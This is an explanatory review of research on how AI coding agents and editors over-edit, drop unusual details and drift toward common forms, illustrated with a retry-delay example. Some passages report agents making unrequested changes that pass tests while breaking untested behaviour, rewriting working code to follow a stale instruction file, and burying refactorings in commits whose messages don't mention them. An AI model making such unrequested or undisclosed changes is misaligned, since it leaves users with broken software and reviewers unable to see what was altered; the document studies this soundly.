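def pay(job, attempts=4):
    for i in range(attempts - 1):
        if send(job):
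            return True
        time.sleep(37)
    return False
```

The function makes three attempts instead of four, and deleting "- 1" fixes it. The invented payment provider in this example blocks any client that retries within 35 seconds, so the 37-second wait is necessary even though it looks arbitrary. The tests skip the wait to run quickly, so they pass with any delay.

Suppose an agent fixes the loop but also replaces the 37-second delay with `2 ** i`, a standard pattern that waits 1 second, then 2, then 4. All the tests pass and the code looks more conventional, but the provider blocks the client at the first retry. Most research on AI code editing measures how large an edit is or whether it is needed to pass the tests, and neither measure would single out the changed delay.

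### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built 400 repair tasks from working Python functions of about ten lines each. They put one or two small bugs into each function, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. Because they planted the bugs, they knew a small repair for every task. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

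Their main measure uses edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another. They divide it by the length of the longer version to get d:

excess edit distance = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

A score of zero means the model changed as much code as the known repair did. If a function has 100 tokens and a one-token bug, a model that fixes the bug and adds 25 tokens scores 26/125 − 1/100, or about 0.20. Among repairs that passed the tests, the average score across 50 model settings was 0.195. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.070 and passed on 91.8% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.299 and passed on 80.8%.

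In one task, a function needed only one line corrected. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to check the inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. The one-line repair passes the same five tests. The researchers gave the function to 20 models. Among those whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

A high score can reflect a different but reasonable fix. When an annotator checked 100 high-scoring repairs that passed, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. The prompt also ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the word "complete" may have encouraged models to add code.

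### Asking the model to keep the original

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a three-line limit on edits cut it from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged.

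In grammar correction, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 missed more errors when Karpo and Chernodub asked it for the smallest possible edits. The code benchmark may not show this trade-off, because all its bugs have tiny repairs, while real bugs can need much larger changes. When the repair is tiny, asking for small edits does little to stop a model from making it.

Letting models reason before they answered had mixed effects. With the original prompt, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, but slightly increased them for Opus 4.7. When models were asked to preserve code, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but led DeepSeek V3.2 to make larger edits.

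Excess editing did not reliably fall as models got larger either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, bigger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### What the extra code does

To see what the largest edits contained, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs by five frontier models. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5 and could have several labels.

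| Type of over-editing | Share of large edits | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Adds broad checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solves the task again in its own way |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changes outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adds extras such as plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adds backup resources or fixed data |

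Contract drift is the most worrying type for rare detail. A function's contract is what the rest of the program can rely on it to do. One function in the benchmark recorded processor use as JSON records, one per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the function's bugs but also made it write a single JSON array instead. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file one record at a time would probably break.

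Defensive checks can remove intended behaviour, even though they seem safer. For example, a developer may want a program to crash on a malformed record so that somebody notices. A check that skips such records would hide the problem.

The 34.7% covers only the largest edits, which were about 6% of passing repairs. GPT-5.5 also labelled the rest, and in the combined results, about one in five of all 8,195 passing repairs showed contract drift. This estimate is rough because five models that labelled a sample agreed only moderately on this category (a kappa of 0.40).

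### Which changes did the tests need?

A study of whole software projects found more favourable results. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) analysed 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote using the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI. Most patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks based on real issues. The rest were for DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

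The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if undoing it made a test fail, and as unneeded otherwise. They graded the human developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Much of the difference was tests and documentation, and in code alone the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, three Gemini Flash models left more, and the other four showed no clear difference. On DeepSWE, the share of needed blocks was about equal (79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers).

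Very little of the unneeded code was left over from debugging. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, only 154 came from steps in which the agent was exploring or testing an idea. Agents added most of the rest while writing the fix itself, so removing debugging code would hardly reduce the total.

Tests miss some behaviour, which weakens the comparison with developers. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore wrote short programs that ran the code with and without each unneeded block. Removing the block changed the code's behaviour in 3,151 of 3,559 cases (89%).

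In 1,263 cases, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block probably did something useful that the tests didn't cover. In another 1,586, or about one for every four patches, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block, which suggests the agent made an unrequested change.

If the 1,263 useful blocks count as needed, the average rises to 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers. Agents then trail developers by 4.5 points instead of leading by 2.3. Twelve models do worse than developers under this count, and none does better.

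This stricter standard favours developers because it uses their own patches as the reference, so any developer block that affects behaviour in the checks automatically counts as needed. If the same generous rule applies to agents, they lead again, by 0.8 points. The study is good evidence that patch size exaggerates over-editing, but it doesn't establish that agents are more careful than developers.

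### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two measures can give opposite results for the same edit. In the payment function, two unchanged lines separate the loop from the delay, so Goel and colleagues' method would treat an agent's changes to the loop and the delay as two blocks. Undoing the new delay breaks no test, so the method would correctly mark it as unneeded.

But if the agent also rewords the line `if send(job):`, all three changes become one block, because the method joins changes with at most one unchanged line between them. Undoing that block brings back the original bug, so the method counts the whole block as needed, including the wrong delay. It could count GPT-5.4's 60 inserted lines as needed for the same reason if they were in the same block as the fix. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's are successful patches with a single code block, which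 always score 100%.

Edit distance has a different weakness: it penalises harmless additions as heavily as harmful ones. In the 26-token body of the payment function, an agent that fixes the loop and replaces the delay gets an excess of 0.12. One that fixes the loop, keeps the delay and adds a short line to log each failure gets 0.19, although only the first edit would get the client blocked.

The tasks also differed greatly. A one-token bug in a ten-line function leaves little room for useful additions, whereas a real issue can require changes in several places. Agents in a repository can read the surrounding code and run tests, while the models in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark saw one function and answered once. No model appears in both main comparisons, and most of the models in the repository study are newer, so some of the difference could be due to improvements in the models.

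Asking a model to preserve code may also work less well in repositories. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier study of repository-level patches in which asking for minimal changes barely helped.

### Why a reviewer may miss the change

A reviewer could still catch the new delay by reading the patch, but agents often mix such changes with other work. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that patches for reported issues frequently contain unnecessary or unsafe refactoring (restructuring code without intending to change what it does). According to *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. A reviewer who reads only the commit message "Fix number of payment attempts" has no reason to check the delay.

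Sometimes the damage appears only during later work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes how Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, updated a scheduling library for Python 3. Its changes passed the tests for that task and the next one. In their own version of the update, the project's developers had defined an alias for the whole module, and code they added later relied on it. The agent's version lacked the alias, so 8 of 10 tests failed during an unrelated task. The case shows that an untested requirement can stay broken unnoticed through later tasks, although the alias wasn't an unusual detail.

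### A pull towards the usual meaning

Neither edit size nor a test-based check shows whether a model made the code more like common code. Agents also rewrite working code for other reasons. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects with an outdated instruction file. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewrites, and Claude Code made none even without it. These rewrites are weak evidence of a preference for common code, because the agent was following bad instructions.

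Better evidence of direction comes from programs that give familiar names new meanings. Python allows a program to swap two built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After this line, `print` measures length and `len` displays text. To display the length of `x`, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))`, even though it looks wrong.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) added swaps of this kind to 1,000 functions from GitHub. Each swap made the usual code incorrect, and the paper compared the probabilities that models gave to that code and to a corrected version. Every model tested this way, including versions of GPT-3, gave the incorrect code a higher probability every time. In some model families, the larger models preferred it more strongly. Chat models were instead asked to choose between the two versions, and GPT-4 chose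 correctly less than 4% of the time.

A model that merely failed to understand the swap should score near 50%, because random guessing would be right half the time. A score near zero is direct evidence that the model consistently prefers the familiar version, in which the code has its usual meaning.

The 2023 scores are out of date, and later results vary widely. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80%. Asking GPT-4.1 nano to reason step by step raised its score to 14.35%. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test. Models can therefore avoid the failure, and the small models' scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models perform now.

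In a related experiment, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*) gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked them to predict the final values of the variables. In one condition, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, symbols from a rarely used script replaced the familiar ones. The models had to follow the supplied rules in both conditions, but only the swapped symbols had a usual meaning that competed with those rules. Comparing the two conditions therefore helps separate the pull of a familiar meaning from the difficulty of learning any new rule.

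The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with one of the two rule formats tested.

| Model and programs | Usual meanings | New symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, short programs | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5 mini, short programs | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5 mini, long programs | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69 | 49 | 26 |

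On short programs, o3-mini's score fell 16 points with new symbols and 59 points with exchanged meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled both well. But on long, randomly generated programs, Gemini's score fell 43 points with exchanged meanings and only 20 with new symbols. Apparently, a model can use the exchanged meanings correctly in an easy task and still revert to the usual ones in a harder task.

All these models have newer successors, but open models still have the problem. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source coding models on a simpler task. The models had to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error, and which rule it broke if it stopped. They still relied on what they had learned in pretraining and did especially badly when the rules changed the symbols' meanings.

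The models in these experiments had to predict what a program would do without running it, and they didn't edit any code. A coding agent can run the program and see that "+" now subtracts. But running the payment function's tests would not reveal the reason for the 37-second delay, because the tests skip the wait. Nothing in the function explains the delay either, so even a model that follows every stated rule might replace it.

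A matched-pair test could separate these problems. One copy of the payment function would wait 30 seconds and the other 37, and the agent would have to fix only the number of attempts. Repeating the test with a comment that explains each delay would show how much of the loss comes from the missing explanation.

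## What happens to detail when AI edits are repeated?

An author might have one model shorten a report, another translate it and a third reformat it. Each model works from the previous version, so once one drops a detail, later models can restore it only by luck.

Losses can build up as random damage, which is equally likely to affect any detail, or as drift, in which edits turn unusual details into typical ones more often than the reverse. In an invented example, each edit has a 5% chance of changing "11 minutes" to "10 minutes", but only a 0.1% chance of changing "10 minutes" to "11 minutes". After ten edits, about 60% of the copies that began with 11 minutes still have it, compared with 99% of those that began with 10. After very many edits, 98% of all copies give 10 minutes, whichever number they started with. If both chances were 5%, the copies would end up evenly split. Telling drift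 from random damage therefore requires checking which values the copies end up with, as well as how much detail they lose.

### Twenty edits to a work document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests repeated editing with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments in 52 professional domains. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need. Every task is reversible. In one, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so the researchers can score the result against it instead of writing a reference answer.

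A separate program for each domain compares the parts of the two documents. For recipes, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score, and tips make up 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

The main test chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, for each of 19 models. The table shows average scores in percent for six of them. The last column gives the calculated score after ten round trips if each kept the same share as the first.

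| Model | 1 round trip | 5 round trips | 10 round trips | 10 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0.04 |

A model's score after one edit is a poor predictor of its score after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten.

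The damage mostly came in large steps. For every model, round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Only 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had such a drop, so most of the loss behind its score of 80.9% came from a minority of runs.

There seem to be no published scores for models from late 2026. They may well do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 released 16 months apart. The researchers work at Microsoft, whose *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and adds that production systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools. It gives no scores for such systems.

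### Which documents suffer, and how?

Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Models did much worse in domains such as music notation and earnings statements.

The evidence is mixed on whether unusual formats lose the most detail. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, science and engineering files, such as satellite data, averaged 97.3%, while everyday documents, such as calendars, averaged 89.9%. Repetitive documents lost less than natural prose. A repetitive file contains many examples of its own pattern, which may make even odd content easier to reproduce.

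The four models tested with basic tools to read files, write files and run code scored 6 points lower on average than they did without them. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools did not limit the models to small changes, as an edit format that leaves other text untouched would. GPT-5.4 still wrote out files itself in about half of its tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so in about four-fifths.

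Laban and colleagues also split the losses into deleted and corrupted content, for 38 domains with parts that a program could count:

coverage = parts in the output ÷ parts in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine and scores 0.7, the missing ingredient accounts for 0.1 of the lost score (deletion), and errors in what remains account for the other 0.2 (corruption). Deletion explained 70 to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The better models' errors are harder to notice because they are mostly corruption, which leaves the document at roughly its original length.

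In DELEGATE-52, corruption includes broken formatting, wrong order and changes that the model failed to undo, as well as substitution. The paper shows that damage accumulates, but not whether it drifts towards typical content, because the researchers did not check whether wrong values were more typical than the right ones they replaced.

### Why does the loss slow down?

All six models in the table lost less than a constant rate of loss predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after one round trip. At a constant rate, it would have scored about 72% after ten, but it scored 80.9%. This comparison is rough because the score is a weighted similarity, not the share of facts that survived.

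One possible reason is that fragile content goes first. Suppose a quarter of the content is fragile and each round trip preserves 87% of it, while the rest always survives:

after 1 round trip: 75 + 25 × 0.87 ≈ 96.8%

after 10 round trips: 75 + 25 × 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 81.2%

These figures are very close to Gemini's. If this explanation were true, three-quarters of the fragile content would be gone despite the average score of 81%. A user whose one important detail was fragile would then probably lose it.

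But the same calculation works if a quarter of the *documents* are fragile and the others lose nothing. Differences between documents are very plausibly part of the explanation, because the failures are large and sudden. An average score can't separate the effect of these differences from that of differences between details.

The benchmark also reuses tasks, starting at the sixth round trip in environments that have only five. In a separate test on one environment per domain, GPT-5.4 scored about 87% after ten repeats of a single task, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. Reuse may explain part of GPT-5's result, which rose above the constant-rate prediction only at the seventh round trip. But GPT-5's losses began to slow at the fourth, before any task had repeated. Reuse also can't fully explain the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were already 1.6 to 5.3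 points above the constant-rate prediction after five round trips.

Documents can keep losing detail even after the loss slows. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% at the end, with no sign of levelling off.

### Following single details down a chain

To show that fragile details are lost first, researchers have to track each detail. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, marked 26 details in a 195-word news article about library renovations. They then ran 100 chains, in each of which Gemini 3.0 Flash relayed the article 100 times in a row, with an instruction each time to share "the important parts".

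On average, 34% of the details survived. About two-thirds of the details disappeared within the first 20 relays, and the number remaining then held steady at around nine. The city's name survived in every chain, and the $4.7 million cost was also very durable. Hedges had a half-life of one relay, and percentages, quotes and durations lasted only slightly longer.

Fragile content clearly did disappear first in this experiment, but it was not necessarily improbable content. The model was instructed to select, and the city and the cost are central to the story. The article also shrank to about 50 words, which suggests that the model deleted content rather than replacing it with something more typical.

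A second experiment gives better evidence of drift. The researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 relays, the hedged versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so, and all ten scored within 0.6 points of one another, around 4.4. Random rewording would be unlikely to move both extremes to the same moderate level. Such drift would remove careful hedges as well as exaggeration.

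How much detail survives depends a lot on what the model has to do at each step. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models relay short work briefs six times and told them to pass on the complete brief. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, including names, quantities and prohibitions. DeepSeek-v4-flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats tested. It preserved all of them when the messages were in ordinary prose and it was also told to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim.

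Even in the worst format, a flat list of labels and values, almost all the loss came when the model first converted the brief into the list. After that, the model copied its own version almost perfectly, so the loss did not compound. A constant retention rate of 97.3% per relay would have left 85% after six relays. Loss in other chains may also slow because the first rewrite puts the text into a form that the model can easily reproduce.

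The much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B preserved only 61 to 82% of the facts, depending on the format. Zeng also replaced a correct name with a wrong one partway through this model's chains. The wrong name survived three more relays in 83 to 100% of cases, about as often as the correct name survived in unaltered chains. The model seems to copy whichever name it receives, without favouring a particular answer, though the test did not pair typical names with unusual ones.

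Repetition alone therefore doesn't have to erase detail, since a capable model can copy a short brief many times. The heavy losses come when the model is weak or has to select or transform content at each step.

### Translation there and back

Translation changes nearly every word. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split the results into short factual claims and checked each against the original.

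For both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the average rate of factual loss in news articles was about five times as high when they were translated through Thai as through French. The researchers link such differences to how similar a language is to English and how common it is in the training data. Both models are old, and current ones probably handle Thai much better.

One of the Thai chains began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. By the tenth round trip, Llama had changed this to a $50,000 fine for a bus. By the hundredth, the text described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock and an explosion on the road.

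The chain looks more like an accumulation of errors than a steady drift towards a typical traffic story. "Rock" may be a more predictable word than "slabs", but nothing in the original makes an explosion likely. The number 50,000 was still in the text after all 100 round trips, but it no longer referred to the value of a car.

### Where do rewritten texts converge?

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, devised a way to estimate where a chain is heading. They started chains from 20 human-written texts, ran each for 50 steps with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

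final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* is the slope. Feeding the final value back into the equation predicts the result of another 50 steps. If *s* is between −1 and 1, the predictions approach a fixed point:

fixed point = *I* ÷ (1 − *s*)

The researchers call 1 − *s* the strength of the attraction. Suppose the line for reading difficulty is 9 + 0.25 × initial value, which gives a fixed point of 12 and a strength of 0.75. A text that starts at 20 moves to 14 after one edit and 12.5 after two, while one that starts at 8 moves to 11 and then 11.75.

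Every combination of model, task and property had a fixed point, a value toward which repetition pulled the text. The pull was strongest when models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it without changing its meaning, which is the task closest to editing. Of the four properties, toxicity was pulled most strongly and quickly approached zero.

This evidence comes from old models and concerns tone and form, not facts. Texts can also converge without becoming more typical. If every edit deleted a random sentence, for example, all texts would eventually be empty, and an empty text isn't typical.

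However, models of iterated learning, in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output, give a theoretical reason to expect drift. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), these models predict that a chain of learners moves away from the original evidence and towards what the learners already expect. For an AI editor, those expectations would be its prior.

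*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) directly compares repeated model edits with random change. The researchers asked models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to alter a small program 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Replacing random parts of the same programs produced no comparable convergence, so random damage is a poor explanation for it. The models did tend towards recurring forms, but their task was to vary the program, not preserve it, and the researchers did not test whether those forms were common in training data.

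### When models learn from generated text

Repeated loss can also happen between generations of models, if developers train new ones on text that older ones wrote. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a formula for how rare words vanish. If a word makes up a share *p* of a model's output and the next model learns from *M* words of that output, then:

probability that the word is missing = (1 − *p*)ᴹ

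If a word appears on average once in every 100,000 words, a 100,000-word sample has a 37% chance of not containing it. The chance falls to about 1 in 22,000 for a word ten times as common.

Random sampling alone can remove many rare words, even though it doesn't favour common ones. A word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, as a gene variant's does in genetic drift. But when each generation learns only from the last one's output, a word that reaches zero can't return. If 1,000 different words each start with one expected use, about 840 will have vanished after ten generations. The other 160 or so will appear about six times each on average, which keeps the expected total unchanged.

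Riis proves the result for a very simple model, which draws each word independently based on its frequency in the current text and can never produce a word missing from that text. Modern language models can still produce a word that was missing from their latest training text, and developers usually mix in human writing. The formula therefore shows how words can be lost but doesn't predict actual losses.

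Random sampling probably doesn't explain every loss. In Vanmassenhove and colleagues' translation experiment, the human text used "présidentes" eight times, and two neural systems never used it. If those systems had sampled words at the human rate, each would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of never using it. The eight uses may have come from only a few speeches, which would make a chance loss more likely, but a preference for more common forms seems a better explanation.

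*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports a similar sign that the changes are directional, this time in language models trained on their own output for ten generations. In five separate runs, word forms became more regular and the range of constructions narrowed to mostly common ones. The runs also grew more alike, as the average divergence between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Random sampling alone would tend to push the runs apart, because each would lose different rare forms. Filtering the generated text for quality slowed the convergence.

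## Why does a model with the source in front of it write something more common?

A model with the source in its input could copy every unusual detail, but sometimes it doesn't. One explanation is that it treats the source as evidence of what the writer meant, and an unusual word as a possible mistake. That is a sensible way to correct text, and it fits many of the experiments on this question, but not all of them. Current models copy some very improbable text almost perfectly and fail on some very predictable text.

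### When is a rare word probably a mistake?

Suppose a draft contains a rare word that could be a slip for a common one, as "stained" could be for "strained". Before seeing the draft, an editor would give the rare word a probability of 1 in 10,000 at that point and the common word 1 in 100. The rare word can reach the page in two ways. Either the writer meant it, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or the writer meant the common word and slipped. If this slip happens once in every 1,000 uses of the common word, the second route has a probability of:

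1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The rare word is then right by 10 to 1, even though the common word was 100 times as likely beforehand. If the slip happens once in 50 uses, the second route has a probability of 1 in 5,000, and the rare word is wrong by 2 to 1. (Both results assume that a writer who means the rare word always writes it.)

The same comparison can be made in bits. The rare word has 6.6 bits more surprisal than the common one. A slip that happens once in 1,000 uses has a surprisal of 10.0 bits, so the writer more likely meant the rare word, and the editor should keep it. If the slip happens once in 50 uses, its surprisal is only 5.6 bits, and the common word becomes the better guess.

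The slip rate here is the rate of one particular mistake, so it differs greatly between words. People often type "form" for "from", but hardly anyone types "trehalose" when they mean "sucrose". An editor with good estimates of slip rates would therefore keep "trehalose". "11 minutes" is easier to doubt, since one wrong keystroke turns 10 into 11.

Even 2-to-1 odds that a word is a mistake may not justify changing it. If replacing a correct word does five times as much harm as leaving a mistake in place, the editor should change a word only if the odds of a mistake exceed 5 to 1. If the editor can ask the writer, it can do that instead of guessing.

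This reasoning explains substitution better than omission. "Not sucrose" doesn't look like a mistaken version of another phrase, so if an editor drops it, the omission must have another cause, such as the editor treating the phrase as unimportant.

### An editor trained on other people's mistakes

The right slip rate depends on who wrote the text. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) found 107.8 spelling errors per 10,000 words and punctuation marks in exam essays by learners of English, 5.1 in journal articles, and 2.4 on government, university and similar websites. The learners' rate is 21 times the journals', close to the twentyfold gap between one slip in 50 and one in 1,000.

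Suppose a developer tunes an editor on text in which the slip happens once in 50 uses. The editor learns to replace the rare word wherever it appears. In expert text, where the slip happens once in 1,000 uses, the rare word is right ten times out of eleven, so the editor would replace ten correct words for every slip it fixed.

Similarly, one of the correction systems that Flachs and colleagues tested, trained on artificial errors and learners' writing, had a precision of 55.1% on the exam essays but only 14.1% on the journal articles. They attribute the low precision to over-correction.

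At the published rates, the system made roughly 225 edits per 10,000 words of journal text, close to the 239 errors marked in the reference corrections. But only about 32 of the edits matched those corrections. The system missed most of the real errors and changed about 190 things that were unchanged in the reference, so the number of edits was less of a problem than their location.

Flachs and colleagues conclude that text with few errors is hard to correct partly because systems can't rely on a strong internal language model. This makes sense if most of the improbable wording in a journal article is correct, because improbable wording is then a poor sign of a mistake.

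Retraining the system on about 4,700 sentences from websites raised its precision on website text from 20.0% to 39.9% but lowered its recall from 20.3% to 15.2%. We would expect this if the system had learned that errors are rarer in website text, although it may also have learned the subject matter. The system is far older than today's chatbots, but newer models showed the same weakness in the 2026 competition on historical documents, where they over-corrected most in texts that were already accurate.

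### Tasks with only one right answer

Guessing what the writer meant makes sense only if the source might contain a mistake. In some tasks the input completely determines the answer, so the answer's prior probability shouldn't matter.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can write something more common even with the source in front of it. GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. It got 51% of the messages right when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the scores were 97% and 53%.

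Some of the errors look much like unwanted editing. In one task, GPT-4 had to swap each article with the word before it and change nothing else. Given a scrambled sentence that began "It few with it", GPT-4 wrote "It flew with a few kinds" and continued in nearly grammatical English, dropping the word "would". In another example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. Since 30 is much more common in ordinary text, this is the same kind of error as changing 11 minutes to 10.

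The probability of the input mattered less than that of the output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences with the cipher, so that the output was gibberish either way, it scored 21% on likely sentences and 11% on unlikely ones. That gap of 10 points compares with 38 for decoding, though the low scores make the comparison rough. GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble writing unlikely text than reading it.

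The speech recogniser's choice between two drug names offers a way to describe these errors. There the evidence was an unclear recording, and here it is the model's own unreliable decoding. In logarithms, the prior and the evidence simply add up:

log-odds of an answer = log-odds from the prior + evidence from the input

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, used an equation of this form to measure a prior directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced each one. A random string gives no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, so any preference must come from the prior. Every model favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed between models.

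Cheng and colleagues stress that the equation describes a model's behaviour, and they don't assume the model reasons this way. Their cipher experiment shows that the prior determines the answer when the input contains no evidence. An AI editor has a clear source in front of it, so the prior may matter much less.

Training a model to reason reduces the effect of probability but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated four of the tasks with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

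One possible cause is that a model writes its reasoning in the same way as any other text, so the reasoning itself may favour likely words. Another is that the model may choose a line of reasoning because it ends in a plausible answer.

Models struggle partly because they lack a good method. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on common cipher shifts and worse on rare ones. It tested prompts that spelled out a strategy, and accuracy improved most on the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts explained what to do at the ends of the alphabet. However, GPT-4o got worse at a shift of 10. The experiment varied the cipher but not the likelihood of the message, so it doesn't show whether a better method also helps models produce unlikely answers.

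The preview of o1 seems to be the latest model with published scores on McCoy and colleagues' comparison of likely and unlikely answers. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap may now be much smaller on messages of this length.

### Repeating a typo on request

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Resisting Correction, is close to what an editor does when it should leave a sentence alone. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, two examples of sentences repeated exactly, and then a sentence with something odd in it, such as "larger language models will follow prios over directions". The test checks whether the model, when it reaches the odd word in its copy, gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors".

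Small models usually repeated the typo correctly, while larger ones failed more often. Crowd workers who checked a sample of the task agreed with every intended answer.

The writer almost certainly meant "priors", so the larger models made a good guess at the intended word, but the user had asked for an exact copy. This may also explain why larger models did worse. A larger model is better at predicting the intended word, so it will correct more typos that it should have copied unless its ability to follow the instruction improves just as quickly. McKenzie and colleagues similarly hypothesize that larger models have a stronger prior for grammatical sentences that is harder to override.

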